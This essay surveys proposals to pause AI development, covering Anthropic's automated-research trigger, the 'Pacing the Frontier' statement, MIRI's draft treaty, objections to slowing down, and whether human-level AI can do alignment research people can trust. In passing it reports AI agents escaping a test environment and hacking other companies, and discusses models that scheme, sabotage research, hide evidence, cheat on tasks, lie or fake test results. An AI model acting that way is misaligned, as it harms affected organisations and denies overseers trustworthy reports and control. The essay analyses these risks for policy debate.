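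The evidence had been thin in February too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think this evidence established it. Outsiders cannot easily check a trigger that depends on whether 16 employees think a model could do a junior colleague's job.

By August Anthropic had a better test of whether AI could replace its researchers, in which a model has to find the underlying cause of problems that staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and that the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test is a good basis for triggering a pause because it produces a score and has a threshold set before any model reaches it. But finding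 the cause of a known problem is easier than deciding which problems to work on, so a model could pass and still be a poor substitute for a senior researcher.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. This appears to meet the threshold when compared with the old pace, but may not when compared with what the pace would be today without AI, which Anthropic also considers. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, progress without it would be 1.2 times the old pace, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is only about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, three times the old pace, the ratio is 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, which is over the threshold. By late 2026 Anthropic was close enough to the threshold that the wording of the rule and the error in the estimates could determine whether it had been met.

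Some people doubt that these trends lead to a runaway at all. In *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, an analyst at the technology research firm Constellation Research thinks that today's models write and code well but that there are limits to how far they can replace people, though this is more an impression than an argument. Favaro and Clark give stronger reasons for doubt themselves. Good research judgment may not come from more chips and data, in which case progress would stall until someone has a new idea, or energy and chip production may run short first. They think a stall is unlikely because none of the trends they measure has slowed yet. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

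Anthropic treats the doubled pace as an early warning. It is most worried about automated research that gives the equivalent of 1,000 to 10 billion times more computing power within a year. If progress in a normal year is 9-fold, as in Anthropic's example, a 1,000-fold gain is only about 3.1 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. If the measurements are uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the company could already be at the lower edge of that range by the time it is sure that the pace has doubled. A lower threshold with a milder response would give more warning. Anthropic writes that adding one may be sensible, but it had not done so by July.

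### From one company's promise to a common one

A trigger that binds only one company has the weakness Anthropic complained about in February. In June, Favaro and Clark argued for having the option to slow or pause AI development. They expected Anthropic to use it if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify this. They think a useful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They do not specify what to measure or who should judge it, but promise research and meetings on these questions.

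The following month, employees across the industry asked governments to help, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, 1,134 people signed it. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

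The signatories' one request is that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reasons are that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

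They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not set a threshold, say who would judge whether it had been crossed, promise that their employers will stop, or explain how a slowdown would end. The statement contains none of the five parts of a trigger, though the tools they request might make some of them possible.

That restraint probably explains why so many people signed. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but he signed because he thinks there should be a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down. Both can support building the tools, but they might disagree about when to use them. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

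Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the signatories understate the danger. They want time to "address emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean recent security breaches, but Soares suspects that many signatories mean human extinction. He also objects to their hope for better security and oversight, because he doesn't expect either to hold back AI that is rapidly improving itself. If he is right, even a well-designed trigger that waits for automated research to begin could come too late.

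## The case for stopping before human level

If Soares is right that oversight cannot restrain self-improving AI, AI development has to stop before AI can automate AI research. Campaigners for this earlier stop oppose waiting until human level because they think governments and companies may find it too hard to stop there, and AI at that level may not give reliable help with alignment.

### Why a pause gets harder to start

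Michael Dickens makes the practical case in *pausing ai at human level seems harder than pausing asap*, a forum essay from July 2026. Dickens counts AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. An immediate pause would also be hard to achieve, but Dickens expects a pause at human level to be harder, for four reasons.

The most obvious obstacle to pausing at human level is money. AI that can do most jobs is worth an enormous amount, so companies and their lobbyists will fight a pause hardest just when the proposal calls for one. Listing AI companies on the stock market would probably increase the opposition, because many more people would own shares that lose value in a pause.

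Dickens also points out that AI able to speed up safety research can speed up capability research too, and probably by more. Gains in capability are easy to measure, and AI tends to do best at measurable tasks, as METR also found. Such AI also makes a pause harder to enforce. As long as AI research takes a team of PhDs, inspectors have a limited number of people to watch. They would struggle to catch one person in a garage doing the same work with the latest model. That person would still need chips for large experiments, so the worry is strongest for research on algorithms.

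The third reason applies to a company that plans to spend its lead, as in Plan C. The company would certainly lose profits by pausing, and a rival might cause a catastrophe anyway, while continuing might not cause one. Dickens does not expect the company's leaders to weigh these risks rationally, because they have strong motives to believe that the next model will be safe. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a threshold that its models were close to crossing fits this worry, although the company gave other reasons.

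AI that can replace most human labour would change the economy and society so much that nobody can predict what the world will look like. A plan that relies on today's governments and institutions may no longer work by then.

People may also fail to notice when AI becomes dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team writes that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. A government that tries to stop just short of the danger could therefore overshoot.

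Governments that want to stop at human level would have to start long before AI gets there, because a pause takes time to negotiate and put into effect. If that takes two years and METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow about 100-fold in the meantime, from a week of work to about two years.

### What an early halt gives up

Dickens also says a later pause might be easier because the public, which already dislikes AI, will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. Political support for a pause may therefore be greatest at about human level. Dickens hopes this support will outweigh the financial incentives against pausing but does not want to count on it.

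The evidence of danger should also be better by then. Politicians are more likely to act on a model that has sabotaged research than on a forecast that one might. But a scheming model would try not to give them that evidence, so waiting for it is risky.

An early pause might even make a later one less likely. If governments stopped AI development for a year and nothing useful came of it, voters might refuse to do it again. But a first pause would also leave behind inspectors, chip registers and practical experience that would help with a second. A treaty would leave much more of this behind than a short pause by one company.

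The greatest loss from stopping before human level is the help that more advanced AI could give. Under Greenblatt and Larsen's rule, a safety team works about 1.9 times as fast with AI that triples the pace of AI research, and 2.6 to 15.8 times as fast with AI at Min-H, the minimum level for a handoff. The team would need a halt of 7 to 41 years at the lower level to match five years of work at Min-H. A treaty enforcing the halt, if it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, would have an 87% chance of lasting 7 years but only a 44% chance of lasting 41.

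Kokotajlo makes a similar point in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. He thinks a decade of alignment research by people alone probably would not be enough. He finds it plausible that a few years could be enough with a billion human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. But he assumes that these AI researchers are aligned and honest, and MIRI doubts that anyone could be sure they are.

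### Why MIRI would not rely on AI for alignment research

The MIRI team accepts that automated alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan for it and were much more careful than they are today. But it calls relying on this approach "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", for two main reasons.

One argument for stopping before human level is that aligning superintelligence may be too difficult for the first human-level systems to work out quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them adds to the risk that the research is supposed to remove.

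The other concern is that these first systems may not give honest help. For the plan to work, either the AI must be aligned and trying to solve the problem, or people must be able to get useful work out of misaligned AI by controlling it. The team thinks each is unlikely on its face, and that it would be hard to be justifiably confident in either.

The first part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because the plan needs only one of the two conditions to hold. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI is aligned and, if it is not, a 40% chance that control works. The chance of getting honest work is then 64%. If honest AI has a 50% chance of solving the problem in time, the plan has a 32% chance of success. These numbers are made up, but a plan like this can have a real chance of success even when each condition is unlikely to hold.

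The point about confidence is harder to answer. Even if the chance of honest work is 64%, a company that cannot tell honest work from sabotage does not know whether to act on the results, however convincing they look to its researchers.

The team also bases its pessimism on how today's models behave. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The team considers these problems far easier than aligning superintelligence, and expects some harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. These failures in today's models are good evidence that current alignment methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that AI cannot help find better ones, because until recently people did nearly all alignment research.

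### MIRI's draft agreement

The team wants to halt AI development before any system can automate AI research. The United States and China would start and jointly govern the agreement, and aim for every country to join. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably reach today's most advanced level within a couple of years.

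MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes limits on training, chips and research. The training limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
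| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalent chips | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would make cheating easier | Controlled or banned |

OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so training the largest new model under the agreement would take less than a tenth as many. People could keep using existing models, and governments could make exceptions for some specialised systems, such as medical ones.

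Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have that many. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. A laboratory just under the chip limit could therefore do small projects without supervision, but it would need years to train a banned model.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a similar draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI. It would give countries 120 days to move all larger clusters to declared sites. It describes many of its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

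The research limits are the most controversial part. MIRI's team agrees that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that limits on chips would not last without it. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, the permitted cluster has to shrink by two-thirds a year to give the same protection. MIRI estimates that an H100 chip is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers, so a limit that started at 16 H100s would fall to a single home computer in about four years. The team does not want governments to monitor home computers.

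Progress can also come in jumps. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was alone worth about two years of progress. Another such jump, or a completely different kind of AI that needs few chips, could make the limits useless with little warning.

The ban would cover work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on better ways to train general-purpose AI. Research on uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation could continue. Plan A, by contrast, lets companies study new algorithms and requires them to publish what they find.

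MIRI's team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI would also fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for countries outside the agreement to hire.

A more serious problem is that the agreement may already be out of date. It mainly restricts training, on the assumption that nobody has yet built a model that is dangerous to use. The team writes that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments will also have to control how people use it, which requires more invasive monitoring. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests that models are close to that point or have already passed it.

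Dickens similarly concedes in a footnote that by the time governments have the support and rules they need for a pause, stopping as soon as possible may mean stopping at human level. The two camps would then pause at the same point but still disagree about whether to trust the AI with alignment research.

### When the halt would end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

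The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including religious leaders, politicians from both left and right, and five Nobel laureates. In a poll released with it, about two in three American adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

The statement rules out only superintelligence, so people who want to pause at human level could sign it too. Dean Ball, who later signed "Pacing the Frontier", and others criticised the statement for not explaining how a ban would work. Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

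MIRI's agreement supplies many of those details, including a longer list of possible conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers might first need to spend years solving problems, and experts might need to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong protections against misuse and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor.

The agreement has no end date. The MIRI team thinks a five-year pause might make AI much safer than the current race would, but might not be long enough. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, governments would probably want years to deal with unemployment and the power AI could give to a few people. The team would prepare for a long halt because leaders can always shorten it later.

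The conditions on alignment may be very hard to meet, because researchers cannot test their methods on stronger models that they cannot train. The monitored project could presumably do some of this testing by building slightly stronger systems one step at a time. The halt would then start to resemble Plan A's capability ceiling, but with one project in place of many companies.

A country could also leave early by giving 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The team admits the agreement might fail in other ways. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence first and the risk of breaking the agreement to build it themselves.

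### Making people smarter instead

During a long halt, someone would have to solve alignment without much help from better AI. Many supporters hope that people with enhanced intelligence could do it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such people would still make mistakes but might stop being systematically overconfident in difficult new fields. That would be especially useful in alignment, where a confident mistake could be fatal.

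They say biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches to enhancing humans, and that AI built specifically for biology might help. They are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, but think it deserves far more money than it gets. They present it as one of many ways to use the time that a halt would provide. Another of the book's web pages, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, rejects the idea that enhanced people could compete with superintelligence, so enhancement would have to happen during the halt.

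Kokotajlo is much more doubtful about intelligence enhancement. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked why Plan S, the scenario's indefinite halt, didn't include raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points. Kokotajlo thinks this would take at least about 40 years and would still be very unlikely after 60, even if the world managed to ban AI development for a century. He expects most people to find the technology strange or abhorrent until the first enhanced children have grown up.

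He also doubts that more intelligence would make people more careful, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent. The reader replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced, and that a population whose average IQ was 45 points lower than today's might never have noticed the danger.

Alignment research might need only a small group of exceptional people, which would avoid the problem of persuading everyone. But even a small group would take a long time to produce. In the same discussion, someone who is starting an organisation to study adult enhancement says it seems much harder than changing the genes of embryos, which they think is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. If changing embryos' genes first worked 15 years into a halt and the first children began doing research at 22,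 they would start 37 years into the halt, which is about the length of the longest halt in the earlier comparison.

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because researchers could copy the brains of living adults and run the copies faster than biological brains. The reader who wanted enhancement suggests copying some wise and intelligent people, then trusting the copies to improve themselves and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. People would have to choose whom to copy and would need a way to tell whether the copies kept their values as they changed.

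Emulation may also depend on AI that the halt forbids. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that the available enhancements would probably achieve little before human-level AI arrives, whereas advanced AI could quickly develop emulation. Greenblatt and Larsen's estimate of 3 to 5 years for emulation assumes a huge effort with powerful AI. Without such AI, emulation would probably take much longer, so stopping before human level would delay one of the main alternatives to relying on AI.

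Kokotajlo would rather prepare in several ways at once. Reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects people's privacy could help countries trust each other. Better public debate would also help, as would requiring developers to prove their systems safe before building them. Another commenter in the same discussion would simply keep the halt in place for a century, hoping that by 2126 the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany are now.

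## The case against slowing down

The plans described so far all assume that reaching superintelligence more slowly is safer. Many opponents disagree because they do not think superintelligence will be dangerous, or do not expect it at all. Others take the danger seriously but think a slowdown could do more harm than good. Their arguments are harder to answer, though two philosophers who make some of them still support some kind of pause.

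### Stopping alone hands the lead to others

Suppose three companies are a few months apart and the most careful one stops. Superintelligence would arrive almost as soon, but from a company that worries less about safety. The careful company could no longer study the strongest models, and it would lose customers and influence with governments. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

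The argument depends on rivals racing regardless of what the careful company does. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives an example involving two rival countries in a 2026 essay on restraining AI, which he wrote in a personal capacity. The risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world is a compromise between what the two countries want.

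A government that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Carlsmith does not put values on the outcomes, but simple ones show when holding back is better. Let a world that the government leads be worth 1, a world that its rival leads be worth v, and extinction be worth 0. If the compromise is halfway between the first two, then

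rushing alone = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

both holding back = 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2.

A government should hold back for as long as its rival does if it considers a rival-led world more than about a ninth as good as one it leads itself (v above about 0.11).

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Two governments in a stag hunt can race only because each expects the other to. But Carlsmith warns that leaders who do not believe in the danger will race anyway, and one such rival is enough to make cooperation fail.

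The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks a company should now stop even without an agreement. Mowshowitz wrote the piece in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked other companies. Irving argues that if one company stops, it becomes easier for the others to stop, and that the situation is now dangerous enough to justify going first. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less confident in his position than he had been two weeks earlier.

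A company with poor security may also lose its lead by racing. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, says this in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it is still improving itself, and the American developer could not slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

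These replies help most when rivals are also worried about the danger. If a rival sees no danger, a company that stops and falls behind probably achieves little beyond publishing its safety research. A company that slows down only while it is still ahead mostly avoids this problem.

### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The simplest version of the argument supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy if

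(1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

Few people would accept that conclusion. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The calculation also includes only people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges, so it leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out.

The choice is usually when to launch superintelligence, not whether to. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, to 18%. But Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average, so each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of saving them. This reduces their chance of being saved by 2 points, so there is little reason to wait, and the best delay in *Optimal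 Timing for Superintelligence* is 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, while deaths during that year reduce the chance of being saved by only about 1.3 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk is still about 19%.

These delays depend heavily on the death rate. Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, which is consistent with 170,000 deaths a day. This is a better figure for the next few years than 2.5%, because most people alive today are far from old age. A reader who cares mainly about future generations would count only other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics, which Carlsmith puts at roughly 0.1% a year. The first row below is Bostrom's own case, and the other two use Carlsmith's rates in the same model.

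| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths, at today's rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Other threats to humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

The longer waits are too long because they assume safety work keeps cutting the risk by a tenth a year for decades. Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, is probably worth it. But he criticises campaigners who would wait for something close to proof of safety, because every year of waiting has a downside.

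Bostrom also models safety work whose pace changes over time. Progress is moderate until AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the paper deliberately leaves undefined) exists, then very fast for a few months because researchers can study the real system and get its help. In one scenario with a 20% initial risk, this burst and the year or so after it cut the risk to about 10%. A further year would lower it by only half a percentage point more, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

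Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is close to the proposal to slow down at human level, and he gives much the same reasons. The main differences are that he would often speed up AI development before that point and would usually pause for months or a few years instead of a decade.

Among the kinds of pause that Bostrom compares, one company using up its lead to slow down is relatively attractive, because it needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government ban could remain after it is no longer needed, and if the ban were worldwide, AI development could not continue anywhere. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the same worry, citing research on human genomes as an area where society may never lift its bans.

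But slowing AI research need not deprive people of AI. The think tank Institute for Progress suggests moving researchers and chips from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, medicine and safety work. Dean Ball, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wants only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. People would get many of the benefits during the slowdown, though probably not the cure for ageing that Bostrom's numbers largely depend on.

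### Chips pile up during a pause

Under Plan A, countries would destroy new data centres if the deal failed, because the race would otherwise resume with far more chips. Any pause that lets factories keep making chips creates the same problem, which AI researchers call a compute overhang.

Suppose the runaway from human-level AI to superintelligence would take 12 months with today's chips, and governments pause AI at human level while the stock of chips keeps tripling each year. After two years, there would be about ten times as many chips. According to Larsen's estimate for Plan A, a tenfold increase in computing power makes the runaway about six times faster, so it would then take about two months.

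| Length of pause | Chips when it ends | Runaway after the pause | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 8 months | 14 months |
| 2 years | 9× | 2 months | 26 months |

The six-month pause adds only about two months overall. It gives researchers six months with human-level AI that is not changing, which is what supporters of the proposal want most, but it removes four months of the runaway, when they could have studied stronger systems and corrected mistakes. The two-year pause more than doubles the total time, but the runaway that follows is so short that people could hardly react to it. If companies also improve their algorithms during the pause, the jump in capability afterward is even larger.

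Governments can avoid most of this if they keep some control after the pause. Carlsmith wants safety requirements that continue at every new level of capability, rather than a single pause after which the race resumes. Developers could then start using the extra chips in steps.

Limiting the supply of chips would solve the overhang problem more directly, but it conflicts with the Institute for Progress's answer to the downsides of delay, which is to expand the use of AI rapidly during the pause. A company that serves many more customers needs many more chips, and could switch them to research when the pause ends. Governments would therefore have to give up some growth in AI use to keep the overhang small.

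Some people have cited the overhang as a reason to advance AI now, so that progress comes in small, unsurprising steps. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that progress compounds, so a small acceleration today can bring dangerous AI much closer. The overhang is therefore a weak reason to go faster before a pause, though it is a good reason to plan the end of one carefully.

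### Restricting AI concentrates power

If only a few companies or governments may build advanced AI, they could gain enormous power over everyone else. Jeremy Howard (2026), a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made this objection to Anthropic in June. He opposes slowing AI's self-improvement and wants to open it to as many people as possible. But he says anyone who does want to slow down should accept a rule that bars the company with the best model from using it for research on more advanced AI, while letting everyone else do so.

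Howard argues that the most advanced AI would then, by definition, stop improving, and that nobody could build up a dangerous advantage. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite, because it uses its best model for its own research and, by his account, has said it will sabotage others who try.

The rule would not completely stop progress. The company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. That company would then be the leader and have to stop, and another could overtake it in the same way. The rule would also give careless developers the best model. But it is a fair test of whether a leader's call for restraint is sincere, because the leader would have to give up the most.

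A race can concentrate power too. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress note that companies seem to use their best models privately for weeks or months before release. Suppose the delay is three months and a year of AI progress is worth a 9-fold increase in computing power, as in Anthropic's earlier example. The company's private model is then ahead of the public one by the equivalent of a 1.7-fold increase in computing power. With the same delay, the gap would be 3-fold if progress were twice as fast and 243-fold if it were ten times as fast.

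How much power a slowdown concentrates depends on who enforces it. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about national regulation. He compares it to US aviation, where the regulator certifies planes without building any and many companies still compete to sell them. But there is no neutral regulator above the great powers. An international slowdown could therefore push AI development into a single joint project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military power to enforce it. Such a concentration of power is Carlsmith's greatest worry about slowing down. Splitting oversight between independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date would help, but he does not claim this would be enough.

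### There may be little to slow

The proposal is most urgent if automated AI research is about to make progress much faster. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress examined whether it was, and found good evidence that companies were automating their research but much less evidence about the effect on the pace of progress. Anthropic's measurements put its Mythos models above the previous trend, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration.

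Fist and Khan explain that if chips, data or easy discoveries run short, even full automation might do no more than keep progress at its current rate. Progress on tasks with checkable answers might also not carry over to messier work.

Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, is one of the better-informed doubters. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion at over 50%. An earlier interview between Erdil and Patel opened with the claim that AGI would take another three decades, so Erdil's timeline is now much shorter.

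Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host expects superintelligence by 2030, after long arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness. A reader who works with AI every day objects that he sees no sign of this in his job. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

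The main theoretical reply is that software progress does not have to wait for factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can fully automate research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments.

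The evidence has also changed since August, when Fist and Khan relied on a doubling time of seven months for METR's time horizon. METR has since roughly halved that doubling time and estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. It is now hard to argue that automation has had no effect, though a doubling of pace is still far from runaway progress.

Some forecasts on the other side look just as weak. In August the policy analyst Samuel Hammond extrapolated the trend in release dates to a new leading model roughly every day by January 2027. In early December companies were still releasing leading models weeks apart, though Hammond had suspected that the fastest-improving models would stay private.

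Doubt that AI progress will run away is a better argument against slowing down now than against preparing to slow down later. The Institute for Progress suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest automated research and moving resources elsewhere only if AI crosses them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures that would be useful even if progress never accelerates, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that a 20% chance and a 50% chance are both high enough to need a sensible plan.

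If Erdil is right, a slowdown will also be less useful, because years could pass between human-level AI and superintelligence even without one.

### What remains if the danger is real

Carlsmith is impatient with people who accept that humanity might die without a slowdown but reject every kind of slowdown. He writes that their plan for that situation amounts to dying. But he thinks some objections to slowing down hold even for someone who fully accepts the risk.

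One is that algorithms keep improving, and a government can hide research on them much more easily than a data centre. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI halves about every eight months. If a leader pauses at that level while a covert project carries on,

months to catch up = 8 × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ covert project's).

A project with 10% of the leader's computing power catches up in about 27 months, and one with 1% in about 53. These estimates are uncertain because the data would fit the required computing power halving every 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would take between 17 and 47 months to catch up.

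The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic. It expects a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips to need more than a decade to reach a runaway. The estimates differ partly because the formula applies the whole field's current pace of progress to a small hidden project. Carlsmith expects progress to be slower than that during a pause, unless automated research makes up for it. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

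International approval is also difficult because inspectors need to see how a new system works to judge whether it is safe, and some of them may pass what they learn to a rival's covert project. Governments could refuse to approve anything, which is simpler, but then the pause would have no way to end. They could instead share everything, but then the leading country would lose its advantage.

Carlsmith also thinks people worried about AI safety are too reluctant to admit that a slowdown could help authoritarian governments. If democracies lose their lead during a pause and researchers then solve alignment, a dictatorship might use aligned AI to dominate the world permanently. He says nobody should ignore this risk, but he does not say how to weigh it against the risk of extinction.

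Some opponents fear that a pause would become permanent, while Carlsmith fears that it could not be sustained. Both could be right about different pauses, but if a ban is so easy to evade that it can't last for decades, it is unlikely to keep humanity from ever having superintelligence.

### Which kinds of slowdown the arguments rule out

| Argument | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| AI is not very dangerous, so delay only costs lives | Any slowdown |
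| Automated research will not speed up progress much | Any slowdown now, but not a trigger for a later one |
| Less careful developers take the lead | A unilateral slowdown that outlasts the company's lead |
| People die while they wait, even if AI is dangerous | A long slowdown, once safety work has become slow |
| Chips pile up | Mainly a long slowdown that does not limit chips |
| Better algorithms reach covert projects | A long slowdown |

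The objection that slowing down would concentrate power is weak against one company slowing down by itself, but strong against a long international slowdown under a single authority.

The argument about less careful rivals applies most strongly to Plan C, because a company's lead may be only a few months. An agreement between the United States and China would largely remove that problem, but the other arguments against it would grow stronger the longer it lasted, and they are strongest against an indefinite halt. A pause of one to three years at human level, with both countries taking part and limits on chips, would avoid most of these objections if AI is dangerous and the two governments can trust each other to keep to it.

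## Whether human-level AI can do alignment research that people can trust

A pause at human level is worth having only if AI systems can use it to do alignment research that people can act on. That requires three things:

- The AI can do alignment research about as well as top human experts.
- It really tries, and does not sabotage the work, hold back its best ideas or aim only for approval.
- People can tell good results from bad ones.

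Neither checking an AI's work nor having good reason to trust it can make up for a lack of research ability. Checking and trust can partly make up for each other, because people who can check every result have less need to trust the AI, and people with good reason to trust it can check less. MIRI rejects using AI for alignment research because it doubts that a company could be confident the AI's work was honest.

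### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | A measured number improves | Making a model cheat less often on a set of tests |
| Experimental science | Results fit the data and predict new results | Showing that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
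| Conceptual work | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe |

This classification depends on which tests are available. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as experimental science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. People have a good record of judging work like that, but a much weaker one in philosophy, forecasting and politics, where experts still disagree about the main questions.

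Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. Researchers can run a model as often as they like and inspect its internal activity, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Many alignment experiments need less computing power than experiments to make AI more capable. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, since an AI that flatters its users or fakes its test results is bad at other work too.

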